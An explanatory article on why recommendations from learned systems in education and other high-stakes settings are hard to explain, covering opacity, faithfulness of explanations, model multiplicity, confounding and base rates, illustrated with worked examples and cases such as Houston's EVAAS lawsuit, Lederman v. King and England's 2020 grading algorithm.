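# Unexplainable recommendations from learned systems, and the demand for explanation in education and other high-stakes settings

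## What does it mean for a learned system's recommendation to be unexplainable?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour is fitted to records of past cases rather than set by rules that somebody wrote out. Schools and universities use learned systems to identify students who may fail, choose exercises, help with marking and sort applicants. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use similar systems to score borrowers, patients, defendants and benefit claimants. People call a recommendation unexplainable when they cannot get an account of why the system produced it, or when the account they get makes no sense to them. The word covers several complaints, and a remedy for one may not resolve the others.

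### From past cases to a score

An early-warning system is a program that predicts which students are likely to fail a course or drop out. It can use a rule written by a person, and *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) gives the example of one that triggers a warning whenever a student's grade average falls below a certain level. Somebody chose that level and can say why. To build a learned system, developers instead run a fitting procedure that searches the records of former students with known results for patterns separating those who failed from those who passed.

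An invented case shows the whole process. Halfway through a course, a college notes two facts about every student: whether attendance has been poor and whether quiz marks have been poor. Each piece of information that a system takes in about a case is a feature, so this system has two. The college's past students fall into four groups of equal size, and these are the shares of each group that went on to fail:

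| | Good quiz marks | Poor quiz marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Good attendance** | 4% | 20% |
| **Poor attendance** | 8% | 68% |

Since the groups are equal in size, the overall failure rate is the average of the four rates, 25%. Fitting the model here only means calculating those four rates. The program then scores each new student with the rate for their group. The college flags students who score above 50%, who are exactly those with both problems.

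The score describes former students who resembled the new one. Of every hundred past students with both problems, 32 passed and 68 did not, and the college cannot tell from those two features which group a newly flagged student belongs with. The college chose the 50% line rather than deriving it from the data, so a full explanation of a flag has to account for that choice as well as the score.

Wisconsin launched a real system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System, in 2012. According to a help page from the state's Department of Public Instruction, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of very similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. The department set the threshold at 78.5 and let schools choose another. A student counted as high risk if the score plus its margin of error was still below the threshold.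 The inputs included attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 40 features, including race, gender and family income. With that many features, a student's score can't be looked up in a small table.

The Wisconsin department withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it considered the system's future, but early warning systems remain common. In a federal survey, 52% of respondents said they had some version of one by 2014–15. Massachusetts is giving its students low, moderate or high risk levels for the 2026–27 school year, according to the state education department's guide, *Understanding the 2027 EWIS Data*. The inputs include attendance, behaviour incidents and course performance, and the contractor that developed the models tested the department's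 data separately for each grade.

Being unexplainable is a different fault from being inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues found that Wisconsin's scores sorted students well: nearly 97% of those in the low-risk group graduated on time, against 70% in the high-risk group. A student in the high-risk group could accept both figures and still not know why they were placed there, or why the label should worry anyone when most students who carried it graduated on time. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe an imaginary early-warning system that classifies about 93% of 1,000 students correctly. Only 30 of the 80 students it flags go on to fail, and it misses 20 of the 50 who do.

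### What these systems decide in education

A learned system on a learning platform may choose a student's next exercise. Many platforms rely on knowledge tracing, which uses the student's past answers to estimate what the student knows now, allowing for both learning and forgetting. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a long list of tasks, along with recommending courses, planning whole sequences of study, predicting dropout and automated grading. Grading systems now handle written answers, concept maps and hand-drawn scientific models. Some newer ones use a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that reads and writes ordinary language.

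Admissions offices can use learned systems to evaluate large numbers of applications. Detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a student's essay. Teachers get scores too. Houston's school district rated them by a statistical analysis of their pupils' test results, and the ratings led to a court case.

A high-stakes decision is one that can change someone's schooling, work, money, health or liberty. Kieser and colleagues classify adaptive learning platforms and automated feedback as low-stakes, and the scoring of important exams, early warning systems and admissions as high-stakes. Accusations of AI-written work and the evaluation of teachers are also high-stakes, since a degree or a job can depend on them. Course recommendation is harder to classify, because a student can ignore a bad suggestion without harm, but following one may close off a later degree.

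The stakes depend more on how a recommendation is used than on the software. An estimate of what a student knows matters much more when a school uses it to assign the student to a lower set than when it only selects tomorrow's exercise. Wisconsin DPI told schools to treat its score as a starting point for inquiry, alongside more current local information. Schools that did this were making a smaller decision with the score than schools that used the score alone to decide who got help. Small decisions also add up, and a student who gets exercises that are too easy for a whole year will learn less.

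### Three complaints under one word

A student flagged by the college may ask why and get no satisfactory answer because the method is secret. The student may not know that a score exists, or may know about it while the company that sold the system refuses to disclose the rates and the line. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, grant that firms sometimes have valid reasons for secrecy, because a method can be costly to develop and people who know a rule can game it, as a student might by signing the register and leaving. But they point out that secrecy has little to do with learning from data. A head teacher can also keep a handwritten rule secret, and disclosing it would answer the student's complaint.

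Disclosing a method helps much less if the method is too complex to follow. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that people struggle to understand them even when they can see them all. For them, understanding a model requires at least being able to work out its outputs from its inputs mentally. Anyone can do this with the college's four rates, but nobody can do it with a model that combines 40 features through thousands of fitted numbers, not even the people who built it.

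The remaining complaint can apply even when the method is simple and public. If the college kept its four rates but replaced poor quiz marks with a habit of logging in to the college website before noon, a student with poor attendance who logs in early would score 68% and get a flag. The student could check every step and still have no reason that a person would accept, because nobody can say what early logins have to do with failing. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive rather than "counterintuitive", because "counterintuitive" suggests a result opposite to what people expect, and here people have no expectation to start with.

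Selbst and Barocas retell a medical case in which being able to read the model was enough to catch a problem. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia risk had linked asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew the two diseases could see that this was wrong as a guide to treatment, and could work out that it arose because patients with asthma came to hospital earlier and got more focused care there. If the model had relied on a history of skin cancer instead, Selbst and Barocas argue, even an expert could not have explained the pattern, and would have had no good reason to dismiss it either.

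Critics often blame unexplainable recommendations on models' reliance on correlation, and ask that models rest on causes instead. Selbst and Barocas reply that the causes of human behaviour can be as tangled and unexpected as any correlation, so a causal model might be no easier to accept. They are right that a causal reason may feel no more familiar, but they understate the value of knowing causes. A college that knows poor attendance causes failure has grounds for spending money on attendance, which it would not have if it knew only that the two occur together.

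The division builds on Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by readers' lack of technical training, and by the way learned models work at scale. Selbst and Barocas adapted the scheme and added a separate category for nonintuitive models. A parent who receives a file of computer code may lack the training to read it, but a trained person can read it for them, whereas nobody can do this for an inscrutable model.

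The remedy for a secret method is disclosure, and for an inscrutable one it is a description that people can follow. For a nonintuitive model, Selbst and Barocas look to records of how its makers built it, which options they rejected and what constrained them. People have to find out what a model's reasons are before they can judge whether those reasons are sensible.

### The vocabulary of explanation

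An explanation can cover one decision or a whole model. The college's whole model is the table of four rates and the 50% line. An explanation of one decision would be that this student had poor attendance and poor quiz marks, 68% of such students failed, and the college flags anyone above 50%. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made a similar distinction between "system functionality" and "specific decisions" when writing about European data-protection law. Selbst and Barocas think the distinction is less clear, since anyone who has both the logic of a model and a person's data can often work out the decision. That is true of the college's table, but it doesn't help much with an inscrutable model, where an explanation of the single decision may be all that anyone can offer.

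An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so it serves as its own explanation. If a model is not interpretable, someone can apply a separate method afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation. This explanation might assign each feature a number for its share in the score, state what would have had to be different for the output to change, or give a reason in a sentence.

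A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, so researchers distinguish faithful explanations, which correctly describe what the model did, from plausible ones, which convince people whether or not they are faithful. Suppose the college attaches a text generator to its early-warning system, and a flagged student reads that the cause was low participation in class. The student's teacher finds this believable, but participation is not one of the model's two features, so the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. The explanation from the model with the early logins is the opposite, because it is faithful but satisfies nobody.

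Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize many authors for conflating an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the model. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, may assume that the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They argue that human approval cannot establish faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They say that models described as interpretable need to be checked too. They also propose judging faithfulness by degree, since an explanation that approximates a model always loses something. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats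 validating it as an open problem.

Authors use all of these words inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, distinguish them, recommending interpretable AI in some settings and dismissing explainable AI as fool's gold. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, never of systems. Kieser and colleagues had to correct their chapter after publication because they had given a definition of interpretability for "explainability" and misreported which term was broader in a scheme they had borrowed. Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, found 15 different definitions of explainable AI in 19 studies on the subject in education.

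*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers use "faithful" for text that stays true to what the user supplied, while others use it for reasoning steps that match the model's internal process. A supplier could therefore call a marking system faithful because its comments stick closely to the student's essay, even if those comments misrepresent how the system arrived at the mark.

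## Why is a choice learned from thousands of past cases hard to explain?

The imaginary college's early-warning system is easy to explain because its model uses two features and fits in a table of four rates. Most working systems are harder to explain, for several largely unrelated reasons. Some of the difficulties come from the methods developers choose, and better methods can reduce them. Others come from the records or from predicting something that has not happened yet, and no explanation tool will remove those.

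### Features combine faster than records accumulate

Two yes/no features sort students into four groups, and every further yes/no feature doubles the number. Ten features make 1,024 groups, and fifty make about 1.1 quadrillion, far more than the number of past cases any institution has. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a tool with 43 features, to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Even if each feature were only a yes or a no, they would make about 8.8 trillion groups. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) is based on records of 17,542 releases.

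Almost every new person therefore falls into a group with no past members, so there is no rate to look up. The fitting procedure has to find a formula that uses outcomes in some groups to predict outcomes in others. The easiest formula to explain adds a fixed number of points for each feature. RisCanvi comes close, since it adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

Adding up the separate effects of features gives the wrong answer when the features interact, as they do in the college's table. Poor quiz marks alone raise the failure rate from 4% to 20%, and poor attendance alone raises it from 4% to 8%. Adding both increases to the 4% base gives 24% for a student with both problems, but the actual rate is 68%. A correct formula must add another 44 percentage points only when both problems are present.

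Suppose a student with both problems asks how much of the 68% came from attendance. Changing only the attendance entry would lower the score to 20%, a drop of 48 points. Changing only the quiz entry would lower it to 8%, a drop of 60. The two drops add up to 108 points, more than the entire score. The question has no single right answer, even for a model that anyone can read, because any division of the 44 shared points rests on a convention.

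Fifty features make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and each pair or set might need its own correction. The statistician Breiman (2001) described a method that makes new features by multiplying variables together. He estimated that 30 variables would produce about 40,000 features if products of up to four were allowed. He also gave decision trees, which are branching series of questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A forest, which takes a vote among perhaps 100 such trees, got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. On one letter-recognition task, the forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%.

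Developers can reduce this difficulty by using fewer features or by limiting how they combine, though researchers disagree about how much accuracy that costs.

### The model may use quantities that have no names

Unlike the college's model, whose two features were chosen and named by a person, many course recommenders work with numbers that nobody named. They often rely on matrix factorisation, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explained with film ratings. *Next-Term Student Performance Prediction* (Sweeney, Rangwala and colleagues, 2016) applied it to grades at George Mason University to help students choose courses. The data formed a table with a row for each of 30,754 students and a column for each of 9,085 courses. Grades filled about 0.3% of the cells, and the task was to predict students' grades for the next term.

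Matrix factorisation gives every student and every course a short list of numbers. In one common procedure, the program starts with provisional lists and goes through the known grades one at a time. It multiplies the student's numbers by the course's numbers, compares the result with the real grade, and adjusts both lists slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the program can also use the lists to predict the missing grades.

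Here is an invented prediction with two hidden numbers on each side. The average grade is 3.0 out of 4, the student usually gets 0.2 more than average, and grades on the course run 0.3 below average. The student's hidden numbers are 0.8 and −0.5, and the course's are 0.5 and 0.4. The predicted grade is

3.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 3.1

The first three terms are easy to put into words, but the two products are not, because nobody specified what the hidden numbers should measure. Sweeney and colleagues suggest thinking of the student's numbers as competencies, but they add this interpretation afterwards. Koren and colleagues write that film recommenders typically use 20 to 100 such numbers. Some match an obvious quality, such as comedy versus drama, and others are "completely uninterpretable". People name each number by looking at which films score highest and lowest on it.

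The hidden numbers have no fixed size. If the program doubled every student's first number and halved every course's first number, all the predictions would stay the same (1.6 × 0.25 is still 0.4). But the resemblance between courses would change, so it is an unreliable explanation to say that the system recommends a course because it resembles one the student did well in. Developers often measure resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A second course with the numbers 0.5 and −0.4 has a similarity of 0.22 to the first course. Halving every course's first number changes the similarity to −0.44. Doubling those numbers instead, and halving the students' first numbers to keep the predictions the same, changes it to 0.72.

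Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derived this result for a family of simple models, and found a case in which every item was similar only to itself. They also showed that fitting the model differently, by penalising large numbers in each list separately, determines the scale. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) adds that the problem disappears if developers force all the lists to the same length. Better methods can therefore remove arbitrary similarities, but *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) points out that nobody knows how to interpret the hidden numbers even when they are unique. Loepp, Donkers and colleagues, in *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)*, built tags into the model to make it more transparent, which helps to the extent that the tags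 cover what the model has learned.

A neural network also works with hidden quantities, and stacks them in layers. Each unit in a layer adds up its inputs with fitted weights, applies a simple bend such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the result on. One unit is enough to reproduce the college's table. Let A be 1 for poor attendance and Q be 1 for poor quiz marks, with 0 otherwise. The unit computes H = A + Q − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, so H is 1 only when both problems are present. The score is then

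4 + 4A + 16Q + 44H

H is easy to interpret as "both problems", but a network with 40 features and two layers of 100 units has 14,301 fitted numbers, and its second layer takes the first layer's unnamed results as inputs. Large language models have billions of fitted numbers. Steck and colleagues expect the trouble with similarities to be at least as bad in networks with many layers, because each layer can end up with its own scale.

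### Equally good models flag different people

Fitting produces one model, but many others usually fit the same records about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event very differently. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of them generally give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) points out that the people fitting models therefore could not determine which one had generated the data.

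Breiman was mainly concerned about what researchers conclude from their models. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, asked what happens to the people the models are about. They use "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models of nearly equal accuracy give the same person different predictions. This can happen because two models can make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. The imaginary early-warning system that Kieser and colleagues describe is 93% accurate, so it makes 70 mistakes per 1,000 students. Another system with 70 entirely different mistakes would be just as accurate, and the two would disagree about 140 students, which is the maximum possible. Marx and colleagues proved that two equally accurate models can disagree about at most twice the share of people that either gets wrong, so less accurate models leave more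 room for disagreement.

They then measured it on records of American defendants whom a tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. The best simple model they could fit was wrong about a third of the time. They found another model, one percentage point less accurate, that gave a different prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the best one. When they predicted violent crime, that share was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

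The rival models also implied different reasons for their predictions. For one defendant, the best model predicted a new arrest, while a rival with the same error rate predicted none. The best model added 0.5 points for being 25 or younger, and the rival added 10.3. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation of each model, the defendant's outcome would still depend on which model somebody had picked.

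Something similar happens with student records. Kuzilek and Cavuş (2024), in *Rashomon effect in Educational Research*, trained 424 models on data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. The models used six background facts, such as age, region, previous education and neighbourhood deprivation, to predict whether students would pass. Depending on the course, between 232 and 384 of the models performed nearly as well as the best. Taken together, these models relied most on neighbourhood deprivation and previous education. An earlier study of the same university's data used a single decision tree and ranked region and deprivation highest. If a university used one such model to identify the main reasons its students fail, its answer would depend partly on which model it chose.

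The best evidence on whether disagreement between models affects actual decisions comes from a field experiment in admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective American university, using the same features but slightly different past records. The models were about equally accurate, but they put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. On average, seeing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This is reassuring where officers read the whole application and treat the score as a rough signal, but it is much weaker evidence about colleges that put students on a list by score alone.

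Multiplicity may also be milder than it appears from the COMPAS figures, because Marx and colleagues searched for the competing models that disagreed most. Singh and Castillo found in the Catalan prison records that models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups agreed far more than the worst case allows, even when their weights differed. For the remaining disagreement, they propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns. This policy would not transfer directly to schools, where a student with a low score may miss the help that a flag brings.

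Another remedy is to average many models. Breiman found that this gave more stable and more accurate results, but Singh and Castillo object that the combined model is harder to interpret. Marx and colleagues recommend measuring how much the models disagree and reporting it alongside the error rate. Better data can reduce the number of good models. But when two models fit the records equally well, no explanation method can establish which one is based on the right reasons.

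### A good predictor can be bad advice

A feature can predict failure without causing it. Suppose a college with 1,000 students records who attended extra tutoring, and suppose these were the results:

| | Attended tutoring | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| **Already struggling** | 80 students, 50% failed | 20 students, 70% failed |
| **Not struggling** | 20 students, 5% failed | 880 students, 10% failed |
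| **All students** | 100 students, 41% failed | 900 students, 11% failed |

Students who attended tutoring failed less often than those who didn't in both rows, but far more often overall, because most of them were already struggling. A system with no feature for earlier struggles would learn that tutoring is a warning sign. It could accurately report that attending tutoring had raised a student's risk score. If tutoring helps, a student who stopped going because of that report would be more likely to fail.

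People draw causal conclusions even when nobody offers them. Breiman showed Colorado judges a decision tree built to predict how long criminal cases took. One branch separated out "District N", where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree contained no information about who was at fault for the delays.

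Another weakness of course data is that students do not take courses at random. *Grade prediction with course and student specific models* (2019) notes that degree requirements determine much of what they take. If a statistics course attracts mostly students who are confident in mathematics, their good grades are weak evidence of how other students would do if they took it on a recommendation.

Other features may be impossible for a student to change, whether or not they are causes, so an accurate explanation based on them would give the student nothing to act on. Kaushal (2025), in *AI-Driven Early Warning Systems for Student Success*, found that fixed demographic features accounted for 68% of the feature importance in predictions about online students. In Sweeney and colleagues' grade model, the student's race was among the more informative features.

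A better explanation tool cannot fix this, because it describes the model, and the model contains only associations. Finding out what helps requires a separate study of the help itself, ideally one that assigns it at random. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, notes that even a highly accurate model is not in itself an effective way to intervene. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes turning predictions into effective action as a continuing challenge, although it cites an early-alert programme where a comparison of matched students found short-term gains.

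### Some choices are made to gather information

A learning platform may give a student an exercise in order to find out whether the exercise works. Programs that do this are called bandit algorithms, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of these machines has to try several to learn which pays best, and loses money on the bad ones while learning.

Suppose a platform has five exercises on fractions. Nine times out of ten it gives the exercise with the best results so far, and otherwise it picks one of the five at random. The leading exercise then goes to 92% of students and each of the others to 2%. If a student who got one of the other four asks why, the true answer is that it was picked at random, and nothing in the student's record explains the choice better. A message saying the exercise was chosen because of recent mistakes with denominators would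 be plausible, but it would not give the real reason.

More refined versions favour options with few trials. An exercise that helped 6 students out of 10 may get priority over one that helped 65 out of 100, because its true success rate is less certain and could turn out to be higher. The platform then chooses the exercise to fill a gap in its evidence, regardless of what this student needs. Adaptive tests are similar but involve no chance. Yu and colleagues describe them as selecting questions to estimate ability accurately and as efficiently as possible, so a student may get a question because it measures ability well, even if it teaches very little.

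Random experimentation is the easiest of these difficulties to remove. The platform's operators can record every random draw and tell students about it, or they can switch the experimenting off. But switching it off would lose them useful evidence. When chance decides who gets which exercise, the groups are comparable, so the operators can learn which exercise causes improvement, which the tutoring records could not show.

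### An average does not settle one student's case

The full results for the early-warning system imagined by Kieser and colleagues show where its 93% accuracy comes from:

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Students who passed and were not flagged account for 90 of those 93 percentage points of accuracy. Only 37.5% of the flagged students failed, and the system caught only 60% of the students who failed.

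The figures differ because few students fail. The system wrongly flagged only about 5% of the students who passed, but 19 times as many students passed as failed, so the false alarms outnumbered the correct flags. A system that flagged nobody would have been right about all 950 passes and scored 95%, which is higher than the real system's score, but it would have helped no one. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) reports several measures besides accuracy for this reason. The flags are still informative, since 37.5% of flagged students failed, compared with about 2% of the rest.

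A teacher deciding whether to send one flagged student to summer school needs to know more than the average for all 80 flagged students. Kieser and colleagues urge developers to report how uncertain each prediction is, for instance by running several techniques and comparing their results. This would help because some of the 80 may be clear cases and others borderline. But a more personal score is still a rate among similar people, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

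In the first college's table, 68% of students with poor attendance and poor quiz marks failed. Suppose half of those students had paid jobs, and that 80% of the students with jobs failed, compared with 56% of those without. A student without a job then has a 68% risk of failing by the old table and a 56% risk by a table that includes jobs, and both figures describe the records correctly. The college could keep adding features, but each one makes the groups smaller, until most groups contain no past students and the rates have to come from a formula again.

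*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems that colleges buy from outside companies, illustrates the harm with two students. One is coping well but gets a flag. The flag takes up one of an advisor's scarce appointments and feels to her like a judgment that she doesn't belong. The other is an international student who is struggling. Because international students completed their courses at high rates in the past, the model scores him as likely to succeed, and the advisor doesn't hear of him until he fails to register for the next term.

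Even if such rates are accurate, it may not be fair to treat people according to them. More informative records could bring many scores closer to 0% or 100%, but the scores would still be uncertain because the result partly depends on later events, including illness, which questions appear on the exam and any help a student gets because the system flagged them.

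## What happened when unexplained scores decided things in schools and universities?

Several school systems and universities have let scores that nobody could fully explain decide people's jobs, grades or disciplinary records. The cases that went to court are the best documented, because both sides had to file their evidence.

### Houston: a score the district could not check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model estimated each teacher's "value added", meaning how much the teacher contributed to pupils' progress on standardised tests. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and Judge Stephen Smith described the system in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District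 of Texas, 2017).

The model compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The difference was then divided by its standard error, a measure of how far it might be off by chance. The resulting index fell into one of five ratings:

| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
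| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Because the index divides the shortfall by its standard error, it measures how strong the evidence of a shortfall is rather than how big the shortfall is. A teacher can therefore get a worse rating for a smaller shortfall. Suppose one teacher's pupils progressed 3 points less than average, with a standard error of 1.6. The index is about −1.9, which is "below". Another teacher's pupils progressed only 2 points less than average, but this teacher had more pupils, so the standard error was 0.8. The index is −2.5, which is "well below".

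Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30% the following year. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of those teachers "exited", in the district's word, far below the 85% needed to meet the goal, and some may have left for other reasons. The district maintained that it had dismissed nobody on the score alone, but Smith found otherwise in its own records, including letters to four teachers that gave lack of pupil progress as the grounds for ending their contracts.

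Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them. They couldn't see the program or most of the test data, because SAS treated the program as a trade secret. The district couldn't see the program either, and it didn't audit the scores or hire anyone to audit them. It conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score. The union's expert tried and failed, despite having far more access to the computer code than a teacher would have had.

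Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected quickly. The district said in its FAQ that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change other teachers' scores. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on all the others, teachers need everybody's data to check their own.

The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on all the claims. Smith refused it only on the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. The precedent was a case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were gone. An appeals court had held that the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' position was in one way stronger, because experts dispute value-added scores far more than urine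 tests. The district replied that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. A similar argument had helped the state in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case on risk scores in sentencing, but Smith did not believe that a hearing officer in Houston could freely ignore the number the district itself used to define an ineffective teacher.

Smith rejected the teachers' other claims. They argued that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, but one of their own experts agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith also held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers argued that the system was too vague to show them how to improve. Smith answered that they knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, which was definite enough. They also said that the district pressed supervisors to match their classroom ratings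 to the scores. This was disputed, but Smith did not think it would amount to unequal treatment in the legal sense even if true.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas neither decided whether EVAAS measured teaching well nor ordered SAS to disclose anything. Smith wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it and leave the trade secret intact.

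The parties settled in October 2017, before any trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The district also paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs. Amrein-Beardsley, who had given evidence in the case, credits the court with ending the use of EVAAS for dismissals in Houston in *New Mexico's Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston's Precedent-Setting Ruling*. But the district had already dropped SAS in 2016, as Loewus (2017) also reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, so the settlement mainly stopped it from going back.

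The complaint in Houston was mainly about secrecy. The expert's failure doesn't show whether full disclosure would have been enough, because SAS still held back some of its equations and decision rules. Full disclosure would have let teachers check the arithmetic, but it would not have told them what to do differently in class.

### New York: a public method and a score that made no sense

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great neck, on Long Island. New York State gave her 14 out of 20 points for her pupils' growth in 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 the next year, although the two classes had done about equally well on the state tests. The state labeled the second score "ineffective". Her overall rating that year, which included other measures, was still "effective", so her job was not in immediate danger.

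Lederman's complaint was mainly that the result made no sense, not that the growth model was secret, since the state had published technical reports on it. In *Lederman v. King* (2016), Justice Roger McDonough of the state's Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, annulled the score as arbitrary and capricious. He pointed to the unexplained fall from 14 to 1. He also accepted evidence that the model treated teachers of very strong and very weak pupils unfairly, that small classes made scores unstable, and that pupils already near the top had little room to show growth. The ratings also followed a curve, so a fixed share of teachers would land in the lowest category however well pupils did across the state.

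Similar arguments lost in Houston a year later, largely because the teachers there had to prove something different. Lederman used a New York procedure for reviewing individual official decisions, and had to show that one score was unreasonable. The Houston teachers had to show that no sensible official could think the whole method useful. Other teachers had already failed to show this in *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), which Smith relied on. In that case, a federal appeals court let Florida evaluate teachers with test results from subjects or pupils they did not teach.

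McDonough's ruling removed only one score for one teacher. He declined to rule on the system as a whole because the state had since changed its rules. Loewus counted more than a dozen suits over similar evaluations filed around the country at about the same time.

### England: a published method with no student's work in it

The governments of the United Kingdom cancelled school exams in the summer of 2020 because of the pandemic. In England, where A-level grades decide many university places, the exam regulator Ofqual asked schools to estimate the grade each student would have got in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so for most larger classes it used only the ranking. It took the grades from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how the 2020 students had done in previous exams compared with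 their predecessors.

An invented example with a class of 20 shows how the method worked, ignoring the adjustment. In the past three years, 5% of the school's students in the subject got an A*, 15% an A, 30% a B, 30% a C, 15% a D and 5% an E. This year's class therefore gets one A*, three As, six Bs, six Cs, three Ds and one E. The student ranked fifth gets a B, even if the teachers were sure of an A, and the student ranked last gets an E because the past results require one in a class of this size.

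When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the schools had proposed. Most of these were only one grade lower, but some students lost the university place they had been counting on. Four days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades. Students received the grade their school had proposed, or the calculated one if it was higher.

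Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on the day of the results, and a patient reader with statistical knowledge and the school's data could follow the calculation. The method was closer to a set of written rules than to a typical learned system, though most of its content came from past results. But students could not find out what had been wrong with their work, because the calculation used none of it. A student got a B because of their place in a ranking and the results of other students who had sat the exam in earlier years. Students could not appeal against the ranking, which was the only part of the calculation that concerned them individually.

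The method also treated schools unevenly, for reasons unrelated to talent. Ofqual relied on teachers' grades in very small classes, because a handful of past results is a poor guide, and small classes are more common in private schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 at state comprehensives. Ofqual's worry that teachers would grade generously did have some basis. After the reversal, around 38% of A-level grades were an A or better, up from about a quarter the year before, and universities had to find room for students who now met their offers. Dropping the algorithm gave people a reason they could accept, a teacher's judgment, but meant that grades were no longer comparable between years.

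### Wisconsin: a warning that most students never saw

Wisconsin's early-warning system scored children in grades 5 to 8, and counsellors used the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The system made no formal decisions. About two-thirds of districts logged on regularly, according to Perdomo and colleagues. The students who were scored were generally left out of discussions about the system. One student, who had gone to school on the north side of Milwaukee, was surprised that "an algorithm using race to predict our future was even a thing" (The Markup, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, 2023).

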